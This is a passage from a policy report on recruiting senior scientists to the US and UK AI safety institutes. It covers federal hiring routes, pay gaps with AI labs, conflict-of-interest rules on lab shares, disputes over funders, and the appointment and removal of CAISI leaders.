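Scientists on loan to the government can assign work and set a project's timetable, but they cannot supervise federal employees, so someone else has to write the staff appraisals. CAISI could split a research director's job between a borrowed professor, who would set the scientific direction, and a federal manager, who would handle personnel. This would work only if the two agreed on the team's purpose.

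In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentioned guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits as well as federal jobs.

| Route | Who is eligible | Maximum pay | Length | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI open competition | Almost any nationality, any employer | Usually £145,000; more possible for research directors | At least 12 months for research directors | The institute normally has to advertise the post |
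| General Schedule, ordinary competition | US citizens, any employer | $195,200 (Washington, 2025) | Usually permanent | Slow scoring and ranking |
| Direct hire at CAISI | US citizens, any employer | $197,200 (2026) | Extendable to four years | Possible dismissal after a trial year |
| ST or SL post | Senior specialists, any employer | About $228,000 (2026) | Usually permanent | Not for people who mainly manage |
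| NIST critical technical expert | Scientific, engineering and professional staff, any employer | About $290,000 | Authority expires August 2027 | 15 posts for all of NIST |
| Schedule A | Depends on the category; one is for faculty only | General Schedule rates | From 60 days a year to four years | The government bears the full cost |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone | About $163,000 (2025), or unpaid | Two years if more than half-time; no limit if as-needed | No regular staff work, no supervision |
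| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Negotiable; the home salary can continue | Two years, plus up to two more | Excludes for-profit companies |

### Delay and clearance

Even these faster American routes commonly take three to six months, and an IPA assignment can take a year. Lawyers on both sides of an IPA loan have to agree on terms, and an organisation lending staff for the first time must be certified as eligible. The certification is permanent and other agencies can accept it, so a second scientist from the same university should arrive sooner. Before hiring an expert or consultant, the agency has to check that the job does not overlap with regular staff work. Schedule A involves the fewest steps but still tends to take weeks or months.

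A security clearance can take longer than the hiring process. The Institute for Law & AI says a Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Past drug use can disqualify candidates or deter them from applying, which the institute expects to be a particular problem in Silicon Valley.

CAISI's advertisement required a drug test and a financial disclosure but did not list a clearance, so a new research lead might start on unclassified work while waiting for one. If hiring took six months and a Top Secret clearance took a year, a scientist on a two-year loan would have full access for 18 months if the investigation began when hiring did, or 12 months if it began on the first day in the job. The scientist's lab would also have several months during hiring to make a counter-offer.

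### Two years in London or Washington

No public survey covers the pay of research leads at frontier labs, but there are some usable estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda at the Department of Commerce* estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal workers, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. At the 2025 cap of $195,200, that is about $390,000 a year for new PhDs and at least $976,000 for senior researchers. Mahmood gives a median above $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies, which falls between the two. He also mentions a reported offer from Meta of up to $1.5 billion, but that doesn't show what a typical team leader earns.

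The comparison below uses a rough figure of $976,000 for the yearly pay of a lab research lead, though some people earn far more. The multimillion-dollar packages that many UK AISI staff gave up are not directly comparable with this yearly figure, since a package may include shares earned over several years.

Professors' pay varies by university and subject. The example uses assumed, round salaries of £100,000 in Britain and $200,000 in the United States for a well-paid senior professor of computer science. All sums are before tax and exclude pensions, moving costs and bonuses.

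| Person and post | Two years in present job | Two years in the institute | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab research lead, UK AISI at £145,000 | $1,952,000 | About $390,000 | Loses about $1.56 million |
| Lab research lead, CAISI at the GS-15 ceiling | $1,952,000 | $390,400 | Loses about $1.56 million |
| Lab research lead, CAISI as a critical technical expert | $1,952,000 | About $580,000 | Loses about $1.37 million |
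| Professor on unpaid leave, UK AISI at £145,000 | £200,000 | £290,000 | Gains £90,000 |
| Professor on unpaid leave, CAISI at the GS-15 ceiling | $400,000 | $390,400 | Loses $9,600 |
| Professor on loan to CAISI with full university pay | $400,000 | $400,000 | No change |
| Professor on unpaid leave, CAISI as a critical technical expert | $400,000 | About $580,000 | Gains about $180,000 |

The lab researcher would lose almost the same amount in London as in Washington because £145,000 was worth about $195,000 at The New York Times's exchange rate in May 2026. The London figure is probably too high, since the lab pay estimate comes from the American market. If a research lead in London earned half that estimate, the loss would still be about $590,000, or three years' salary at the institute.

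If UK AISI paid a research director £200,000 instead of £145,000, the extra £110,000 over two years would make up less than a tenth of the $1.56 million loss. The value of the lab's shares affects the loss much more. If half of the lab pay came as shares and they doubled in price, the loss would rise to about $2.5 million. If they became worthless, the researcher would still be about $590,000 worse off for moving.

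For the professor, the hiring route matters more than the pay scale. At UK AISI's lower figure of £105,000, the professor's gain falls to £10,000 over two years, and an American professor who worked full-time as a paid consultant would lose $74,000. On an IPA loan, however, the professor need lose nothing. Salary is therefore a weak explanation for a professor turning down an institute, though it could be enough to explain why someone at a lab would.

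### What better pay would cost

The Institute for Progress has published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre, interviewed people at organisations that evaluate AI, and compared its staffing estimates with those of bodies such as UK AISI. It estimated that a "limited" CAISI, which could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards but would skip many secondary tasks, would need $26 million a year. An "equipped" CAISI able to do everything in the plan would need $84 million. The centre has about $15 million. The president's budget request for the 2027 financial year was $27 million, about enough for the limited version.

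Staff account for most of the cost. The model uses a salary of $195,200 for every employee and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs, for a total of about $350,000 each. In the $84 million version, the four main areas of work cost $52 million, enough for just under 150 people at that rate. Almost half of the $52 million goes to developing evaluations and standards. The rest of the $84 million covers managers and support staff, outside contracts, computing and a margin for overheads.

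The Institute for Progress acknowledges that using a flat salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior scientists. Paying ten research leads $290,000 instead of $195,200 would add only about $950,000 a year, or roughly 1 percent of the $84 million budget for an equipped CAISI and less than 4 percent of the $26 million budget for a limited one. Paying the same ten people $976,000 each would add $7.8 million, which is 9 percent of the equipped budget, 30 percent of the limited one, and more than half of CAISI's current budget.

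Given an adequate budget, legal pay ceilings would be a bigger obstacle than money, at least for a handful of people. The political obstacle might be bigger still, since a government scientist on $976,000 would earn more than twice the president's $400,000 salary.

### Proposals for special pay

Several proposals would raise the ceilings without going that far. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would raise the limit on NIST's critical technical experts from 15 to 30 and extend the existing authority to the end of 2035. The change is modest, but it would remove the uncertainty about August 2027. The bill was still in committee at the last update from Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation.

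In the House, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That is more than the Institute for Progress's larger estimate, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. CAISI could hire its own technical experts and pay them above the General Schedule, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. It would no longer have to compete with the rest of NIST for 15 posts. But the section, including the hiring power, would lapse three years after enactment. A research lead who joined in the second year would have little time left to build a team unless Congress renewed the section.

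Both bills would make it easier to hire senior scientists but somewhat harder to bring them in on loan. Before doing AI work for an agency, fellows, contractors and others who are not federal employees would have to certify that they will not perform functions reserved for government. Many people on IPA loans do not become federal employees, so this new requirement could apply to them and limit what they do.

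Mahmood prefers a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" authority, modelled on a Pentagon programme, that would let the head of an agency hire up to 20 specialists outside the normal hiring rules and pay them above the usual range. He adds that OPM could use "critical position pay" to raise the salaries of some AI jobs above the $250,600 limit without a new law. He also proposes a part-time reserve whose members would serve up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs.

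The reserve comes closest to removing the pay cut, since the company could keep paying the scientist during government service. However, 130 days is only about half a working year, too little for someone who has to run a team. CAISI would also be relying on someone paid by a company it tests. The Institute for Law & AI raises a similar problem with its own proposal to open IPA loans to private companies, and would allow them only with safeguards against undue influence.

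The Federation of American Scientists has published two designs for a larger institution. One, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would expand CAISI to between 80 and 150 technical staff at $67 million to $155 million a year, plus set-up costs. It would recruit them with direct hire, ST and SL salaries and retention bonuses, but every scientist would still be under a federal pay ceiling.

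The federation's national AI laboratory would avoid the pay ceiling because its scientists would not be civil servants. An outside organisation would run it under contract for the Commerce Department, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. It could also lend people to CAISI, because the IPA covers federally funded research centres. A lab researcher could join the national laboratory at something closer to a market salary and work inside CAISI after 90 days, but could not supervise federal staff. Recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up. The Commerce Department would also need enough in-house expertise to judge the laboratory's work. CAISI would have to supply much of it, so the government would still need good scientists.

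### Whether higher pay would bring people in

The obvious objection to all these plans is that no public pay scale can match shares in a successful AI company. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that Anthropic might soon be worth $900 billion, compared with about $4 billion at the start of 2023. An early employee's shares could have grown more than a hundredfold in value over that time, even allowing for dilution from new shares. Conflict-of-interest rules may also force a recruit to sell such shares. Raising a research lead's pay from the GS-15 ceiling to the vice president's salary looks small next to these gains. In the two-year example, it reduces the loss by 12 percent.

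Government institutes can't match industry pay, but they need only a few good people who will accept a pay cut, and there is evidence that such people exist. UK AISI has built a technical staff of about 100 on salaries that mostly stop at £145,000. The Federation of American Scientists notes that many leading industry researchers have been looking for university jobs at drastically lower pay because they want more freedom in their research. These researchers might also consider a government institute if it let them publish.

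Mahmood reports that the US Tech Force, a federal programme that places technologists in agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, for cohorts of 1,000. This number is larger but is weaker evidence, because expressing interest takes little effort and most of the places are for technologists in general, not for people who can lead frontier AI research.

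This evidence doesn't show how many more research leads a higher pay ceiling would attract. UK AISI's recruits had non-financial motives for joining, and nobody has counted the people who declined because of the pay. The people most likely to benefit from pay reform are those who would take a smaller pay cut to join, such as professors whose universities refuse to lend them and senior staff at non-profits. Reform might also persuade scientists who have already taken a pay cut to stay for a third year. A research lead earning a million dollars a year would still have a financial reason to refuse.

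## Conflict-of-interest rules for people who come from AI companies

A research lead who accepts a pay cut to join the institute may still own shares in a company whose models it tests. Conflict-of-interest rules determine whether the recruit has to sell those shares, which tests they can work on, and what they can do for a company after leaving the institute.

Four kinds of conflict can arise, and the rules cover some much better than others. The simplest is owning shares or options in an AI company, because the tester may lose money if a bad test result delays a product. Loyalty to a former employer can matter even when no money is at stake, since the tester may have friends on the team that built the model or may have designed its safeguards. Hope of a future job at a lab can influence even a professor who has never worked at one. A scientist may also have ties to a funder or an intellectual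 movement that favours a particular AI policy.

### Shares under US law

The main American rule is a criminal law, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Federal employees may not take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter if they know they have a financial interest in it. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also covers the interests of an employee's spouse, minor children, business partners and outside employer, and those of any organisation with which the employee is negotiating a job.

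The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines a "particular matter" as one that concerns specific people or companies, or a small and identifiable class of them. This includes a regulation for meat-packing plants but not a safety rule for all employers. A CAISI test of one company's model would almost certainly qualify, and a testing standard written only for frontier labs probably would too, but a general plan to promote AI adoption would not.

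The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the financial interest, though the size of the effect is irrelevant. The guide to assets in the Office of Government Ethics' series for agency officials, *Conflicts of Interest Considerations*, explains that an effect on the company's finances is enough, even if the share price does not move. One could argue that a private report on a flaw the company quickly fixes has no such effect, but few scientists would want to risk prosecution to test that argument.

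A research director with a conflict of interest can't resolve it by delegating, because actively supervising a subordinate's work also counts as taking part in it. For example, a director with Anthropic shares could not assign a test of Anthropic's models to a junior colleague and then review the results. Someone outside the director's chain of command would have to supervise the test, which is awkward in a centre as small as CAISI.

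Owning shares in one company can also restrict work on its competitors. In one example in the regulations, an adviser reviews a new cancer drug while owning shares in the maker of the only similar drug, and may take part only because the holding is small enough for an exemption. By analogy, a scientist with a large holding in Anthropic might be barred from work on an OpenAI model if the result would clearly affect Anthropic's business. A scientist who had to avoid several of the leading companies would have few models left to test.

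Selling the shares, known as divestment, is often the practical answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch* notes that federal law has no general divestment requirement, but an agency's ethics officials can demand a sale.

Small holdings are exempt. Under the 2009 edition of the regulations, employees could work on a matter involving a company if they, their spouse and their minor children together held no more than $15,000 of publicly traded securities in the companies involved. The limit was $25,000 if the matter affected those companies without involving them directly. The $15,000 limit was $5,000 until 2002, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002). Diversified mutual funds are exempt at any value, so a recruit can usually keep ordinary retirement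 savings.

An agency can also waive the bar for one person. The official who makes the appointment must decide in writing, beforehand and with full knowledge of the holding, that it is too small to be likely to affect the employee's integrity. The agency must release the waiver to anyone who asks for it, with some exceptions. A waiver would be hard to defend for a research director who holds millions of dollars in shares of a company the institute is testing.

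### Why private shares are harder to handle

The Office of Government Ethics says in its guide to corporate employment that the small-holding exemptions do not cover unlisted shares, whatever their value. A scientist with $14,000 of shares in Google's parent company could help to test a Google model, but one with $100 of shares in a private lab would need a waiver to test that lab's model.

Many lab employees also hold stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares that usually depend on the employee staying for a set period. Neither qualifies for the exemptions, even at a listed company. Both can create a conflict as soon as the employee receives them, even before they vest (before the employee fully earns them). An employee who gives up unvested RSUs on leaving the company no longer has that conflict, but loses the money the RSUs would have provided.

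A recruit can sell listed shares in minutes, but selling private shares means finding a buyer, often getting the company's consent, and agreeing on a price without a daily market price as a guide. Some companies organise occasional sales for their staff, but a recruit may have to wait for the next one and avoid work involving the company's models until then.

The company can help by letting units vest early so that the recruit can sell them. But if it does this as a favour to someone entering government, the payment may break section 209, which bars outsiders from paying federal employees for their official work. If the early vesting is worth more than $10,000, the employee may also have to recuse themselves from matters involving the company for two years. The legal risk is lower if the company has an existing policy that treats all departing staff the same way.

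The timing of a sale can affect when tax is due. An employee whom the agency directs to sell may be able to defer tax on the gain, but only after obtaining a certificate of divestiture. At an assumed tax rate of 24 percent, the certificate would defer $2.4 million in tax on a $10 million gain. A recruit who sells everything before taking the job, to avoid any suspicion, loses the deferral.

### Former employers and continuing pay

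A recruit who sells their shares still has obligations towards their former employer. For one year after leaving a company, a federal employee should not work on a matter to which that company is a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can authorise an exception. The same test applies to a spouse's employer for as long as the spouse works there. This could matter a good deal in San Francisco, where couples may work at rival labs.

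Under this rule, a scientist who joined CAISI from OpenAI would need special permission to test OpenAI's systems during the first year, even though they would probably know those systems best. Someone who stayed for only a year might never test them. The rule covers only matters with specific parties, so a scientist who no longer held OpenAI shares could help write testing standards for the whole industry from the first day.

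The Trump administration has tried to make it easier for people to join the government without leaving their companies. Its US Tech Force takes managers on unpaid leave from more than 20 companies, including OpenAI and xAI. In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that people on this kind of leave can generally keep restricted stock units that vest while they are in government (*Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026)). It reasoned that the units reward earlier work for the company, so they are not pay for government service unless there is an intentional and direct link between the two. The Office of Personnel Management's *Pounding the Rock at OPM* called making recruits forfeit their deferred pay "unworkable".

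The opinion is not much help to a future research director at CAISI. The lawyers considered a large listed company with many customers, and a GS-14 employee who would not make policy and would stay out of matters affecting the company. They did not address the complications of start-up RSUs, and they warned that a close financial relationship between a company and a small agency could cause problems. CAISI is small, deals constantly with a few companies, and would want its research director to have influence.

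Critics think even the Tech Force arrangement goes too far. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that advising on AI while holding AI stock "would have been a no-go" at the time. Cynthia Brown, an ethics lawyer at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, asked whether such staff would work for the public or steer decisions towards their companies. She would prefer recruits to resign first. That would remove one conflict but bring back the financial loss that the administration wants to avoid.

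The Institute for Law & AI expects experts on short postings to be especially reluctant to sell their holdings. It suggests information barriers, which would keep recruits away from files and decisions that concern their company. Agencies could also use contractors, whose staff generally fall outside the rules for federal employees, though separate rules cover conflicts at the contracting firm. An agency could therefore hire a lab shareholder more easily through a contractor than as an employee, even for much the same work.

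### Leaving for a lab

Section 207, in the U.S. Code's *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), limits what people may do after leaving government. Under it, a CAISI scientist may join a lab but may never represent the lab to the government on a specific case, such as a contract or investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for cases that were only under the scientist's official responsibility during their last year in government.

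Senior officials must also wait a year before contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf to seek official action. The law defines seniority mainly by basic pay, and the threshold in 2026 is about $197,000, excluding locality pay. A critical technical expert paid $290,000 would be above it, so a scientist who negotiates a higher salary may also face tighter limits in their next job. The scientist could still advise an AI lab behind the scenes, as long as they did not reveal confidential information.

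### The British rules

Britain handles conflicts of interest through declarations and management decisions, whereas the United States uses a criminal law. Under the Civil Service Management Code, officials must declare any shares and business interests, including those of close family, that they could use their position to benefit. They must then follow their department's instructions about keeping, selling or managing them. The code has no equivalent of the American $15,000 exemption and does not treat shares in private companies differently. UK AISI can therefore agree terms that suit a particular scientist, but outsiders are less able to tell whether those terms are strict enough.

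The Business Appointment Rules generally cover jobs taken within two years of leaving government. A department can impose a waiting period, bar the person from lobbying or forbid work on certain subjects. Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments handled the most senior cases. The government then abolished it and gave senior officials' cases to the Civil Service Commission and former ministers' cases to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards. Departments still decide all other cases. A UK AISI research director would probably apply to the Cabinet Office, which has an interest in staying on good terms with the labs.

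Two cases involving Anthropic show how the system works for the most senior people. Rishi Sunak became a senior adviser to the company after leaving office. In the *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the old committee noted that he had met Anthropic once while in office, at a roundtable in May 2023, apparently the Downing Street meeting that led to the institute. The committee saw no suggestion that he had made decisions in the hope of a job, and the Cabinet Office knew of no such decisions.

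Matt Clifford helped build the Frontier AI Taskforce and advised the prime minister on AI before taking a job at Anthropic in 2026. He planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research. On 4 September Chi Onwurah of the House of Commons science committee called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked the government whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to resolve. Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later, saying he did not want his new job to become a distraction (Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026)). Nobody had accused him of impropriety, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, and both organisations said his two roles had been kept separate.

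### Ian Hogarth's Anthropic shares

Ian Hogarth's case is the best documented at either institute. He was an early investor in Anthropic when he became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology explains that he came under the code for board members of public bodies because the technology secretary appointed him directly. His terms may therefore differ from those of an ordinary UK AISI scientist.

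The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out what Hogarth agreed with the department's top official. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, three AI companies within the taskforce's remit, and in Faculty, an AI company the department considered outside it. Stability AI was also within the remit, but he arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in it instead of selling them. The department does not explain why.

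The sale price of Hogarth's shares was their value on the date he became chair, even if the sale came later. This prevented him from profiting from anything the taskforce did and avoided some of the difficulty of pricing private shares. He agreed not to share confidential information and to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. He remained a partner at the investment firm Plural but would take no part in its decisions to buy or sell companies within the institute's remit.

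He may have given up a large gain by selling. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a prospective $900 billion in May 2026, a 225-fold increase that would have turned a $100,000 stake into $22.5 million.

Hogarth's actual loss was almost certainly smaller in proportion, because Anthropic issued new shares as it raised money, which reduced each early investor's percentage. If his percentage had halved, the multiple would be about 112, and if it had fallen by three quarters, about 56. The calculation also uses the company's value at the start of 2023 instead of in June, when the department fixed his price, and it leaves out tax and whatever he earned by investing the proceeds elsewhere. He might also have sold some shares long before 2026. The size of his stake is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate how much he lost.

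Hogarth told The New York Times that his decision to divest was "expensive" but right, and that it was not trivial for someone with a mortgage. His example shows that divestment can work for a committed investor with other sources of income, but a researcher whose savings are mostly in one lab's shares might reasonably decide against it.

### Would former lab staff go easy on the labs?

Critics of such appointments worry about regulatory capture, in which a public body starts to serve the industry it is supposed to check. Testers decide which abilities to test, how long to spend attacking a safeguard, and whether an ambiguous result counts as a failure. A biased tester could make each decision slightly in a company's favor and turn a worrying report into a reassuring one without falsifying anything. Outsiders would find this hard to detect.

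Former lab staff might also share the labs' assumptions without wanting to please anyone. Geoffrey Irving has complained of groupthink in the companies' safety teams, and recruits from those teams could bring the same habits of thought with them. Selling their shares or recusing themselves for a year would not change that.

The prospect of a future job is also hard to regulate. Section 208 applies once an employee is negotiating with a company or has an arrangement to join it, but not if the employee only hopes to work there. Short appointments probably make this problem worse, because a research director on a 12-month term has to think about the next job almost immediately, and the labs pay best. Longer terms would reduce the pressure but would put off candidates who want only a short break from industry.

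The usual argument for hiring from AI companies is that people without this background can't judge the evidence. The Institute for Law & AI found that most of the relevant expertise is outside government, and that the frontier labs employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. A tester who has never trained a large model may have to accept a company's explanation for a strange result, which is also a form of dependence. A ban on lab recruits would not make an institute independent either. Both institutes rely on access that companies grant voluntarily, so even career officials would have a reason not to offend the companies.

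UK AISI's results are some evidence against crude favouritism. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's and Google's. But companies often want to know about such gaps so they can fix them, and finding one helps a tester's reputation. A finding that threatened to delay a profitable product would be a harder test of the institute's impartiality.

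No documented case shows that a conflict of interest changed either institute's findings. This is only moderately reassuring, because UK AISI keeps much of its research private and few outsiders could repeat its tests. The institutes could check by having a second team, with no ties to the company, rerun a sample of the tests its former employees led. If the second team regularly found more serious problems, the critics would have a strong case.

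### Disputes over funders

People from universities and non-profits usually have no shares in AI labs to sell, but their employers may depend on donors who have views on AI or investments in it. The main American dispute is about staff loaned to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes one such loan. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), worked in the Biden White House in 2021 and 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan, a senior CSET researcher, to help with AI policy. Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. Moskovitz was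 also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021.

Buchanan went on to help design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI staff on these loans might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He also claimed that large AI companies were using the arrangement to promote rules that would hurt their competitors.

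Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Congress created the staff loans to bring academics into government, and that Trump had also used them to hire AI experts. The documents support him on one point, since they show that the government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month, so donors were not subsidising his White House work.

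The sequence of events doesn't prove influence either. Anthropic may have supported the chip controls because it agreed with them, and the Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often choose people who already share their views. But a donor can still affect policy by funding the careers of people with a particular outlook if the government later recruits from that group. Cruz's stronger claim, that companies were directing policy from inside, would need evidence that someone gave instructions or changed a decision to suit a funder.

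This network does have links to the labs. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, had joined Anthropic. Open Philanthropy is one of the largest funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Ties to the movement also came up in objections to Paul Christiano's appointment at the US institute.

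The financial rules barely cover such ties. Section 208 covers the interests of an official's outside employer, such as a university, but not the investments of the university's donors. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He would no longer profit personally, but the charity would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well.

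Membership in a movement is even harder to treat as a conflict of interest, because almost anyone qualified to lead this research has opinions about how dangerous AI is. Scientists might exaggerate a dangerous result if they expect catastrophe, or dismiss it if they think such fears are overblown. An institute can reduce both risks by setting the pass mark before a test begins and asking people who disagree about the danger to review the result. It can also publish who funds the organizations that lend it staff, and how much they give, so that critics can debate the funding instead of guessing at motives.

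## How US leaders were appointed, opposed and removed

A recruit who satisfies the ethics lawyers still needs political approval, which has been harder to get at CAISI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, served for a year, Chris Fall for three months, and Collin Burns, who came from Anthropic, for about four days. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher whose appointment reportedly caused uproar inside NIST, was still in his post more than two years later.

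### Who decides

CAISI's director formally reports to the director of NIST, who is also an under secretary of commerce and reports to the commerce secretary. The Senate has to confirm the head of NIST but not the head of CAISI, so the Commerce Department can appoint or remove CAISI's director within days.

In practice the White House has had a growing say. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, dates the formal change to about April 2026, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, invited two White House officials to manage the centre with him. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The department chose and lost Burns in the same month, but it is not clear whether this happened before or after the invitation.

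Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described several White House officials who had different priorities on AI that June. David Sacks, who had led AI policy, had moved to an advisory council, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing his work. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, did not usually deal with AI, but she helped to reopen contact with Anthropic after the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. A candidate who suits one of these officials may not suit another, and the group keeps changing.

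| Person | Previous work | Who made the choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly, director | White House economic policy | Commerce secretary | February 2024 to February 2025 |
| Elham Tabassi, chief technology officer | NIST | Commerce secretary | Appointed February 2024 |
| Paul Christiano, head of AI safety | OpenAI, then a non-profit | Reportedly the commerce secretary | Appointed April 2024 despite reported staff objections; in post in July 2026 |
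| Collin Burns, director | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Commerce Department | Out within days in April 2026, reportedly at the White House's insistence |
| Chris Fall, director | Energy Department, then MITRE | Commerce Department | April to July 2026 |
| Arvind Raman, acting director | Purdue University | Commerce Department, when he already headed NIST | Since July 2026 |

### The 2024 team and the objections to Christiano

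In February 2024, the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* introduced Kelly, a special assistant to President Biden for economic policy, and Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser. They were safe choices because the White House already knew Kelly and NIST's scientists already knew Tabassi, so nobody overseeing or working alongside the new institute had an obvious reason to object.

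Christiano was a riskier choice. He had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He also had links to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity should take priority.

In March 2024, before any official announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign if Paul Christiano was appointed to the US AI Safety Institute. They feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source also alleged that the Commerce Department had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing, and the choice reportedly came directly from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

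The story relied on at least two anonymous people with direct knowledge of the situation. VentureBeat did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many colleagues shared their view, and it published before Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano had replied to its questions. The sources may have described a widespread revolt accurately, or they may have overestimated how many colleagues shared their anger. The story also came out before the appointment, so it could not report whether anyone carried out the threat. A later Ars Technica report, which survives in part in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, called the VentureBeat story controversial and treated the opposition as rumour. (The headline is wrong about the job, since Kelly ran the institute.) It is reasonable to believe that some people at NIST objected strongly, but there is no sound basis for estimating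 how many.

The complaint about speed was easy to answer, because NIST could not meet the deadlines in Biden's executive order on AI without hiring quickly, as Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists pointed out. But secrecy was already a sensitive subject. In December 2023 members of the House science committee from both parties had criticised NIST for a lack of transparency about grants it planned to make through the institute, including a possible one to RAND, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. Scientists who had followed that dispute would have been quick to suspect another private arrangement.

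The complaint about Christiano's beliefs is harder to settle. NIST is known for carefully measuring things that already exist, such as the strength of a material. The new institute had to measure risks that might never materialise, and a scientist's expectations could influence which ones it looked for. Kaushik told VentureBeat that he understood the apprehension and that the department's leaders had to make sure appointments stayed true to science. If NIST's best scientists quit, he hoped Raimondo would reconsider. He nevertheless called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work the order required, which included chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Christiano was known for his work on alignment, not weapons, so the praise probably referred to his skill with AI models.

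Raimondo went ahead with the appointment, and in April the institute announced Christiano as head of AI safety. The department defended the leadership team as the best people in their fields. NIST published a welcome from its director, Laurie Locascio, but this reveals little about opinion in the laboratories, because an agency head rarely criticises the secretary's appointments in public. The appointment shows that staff opposition, whatever its size, could not block a candidate the secretary wanted.

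### The change of administration

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. Insurance Journal (2025) credited her tenure with the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test models before release. Her departure was unsurprising, since she had come from the previous president's staff.

The scientists below her held non-political posts, but their jobs were less secure than that status suggested. Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that month that neither NIST nor the institute had a permanent head, and that most of the institute's employees were still on probation. Few had completed probation because the institute was only about a year old, and federal employees are much easier to dismiss during that period. Recent recruits were therefore among the most exposed when the administration began to plan large cuts, even if their skills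 were scarce.

Axios (2025) collected reactions to the expected cuts. Jim Secreto, formerly Raimondo's deputy chief of staff, argued that Trump and Lutnick would do better to keep the technical staff even if they wanted a different policy. A former staff member said that Lutnick would lose his own influence on AI if the cuts went ahead. Both had reasons to defend the institute, but the former staff member appealed to the new secretary's interests. Events partly supported that argument, since Lutnick kept the institute and renamed it in June 2025.

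*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he complained at the time that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. NIST still had only an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, and so had no permanent leader who might have argued for the institute's scientists.

The centre continued to do technical work after it was renamed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the centre who said it was still testing frontier models in mid-2026, as it had under Biden. Christiano was still head of AI safety.

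### Collin Burns, April 2026

Burns was an unusual choice for director, a job that has mostly gone to people who know government. He had worked at two of the main AI companies. MeriTalk, a news site for government technology, reported that his LinkedIn profile listed him as a member of technical staff at Anthropic since December 2024, and he had worked at OpenAI before that.

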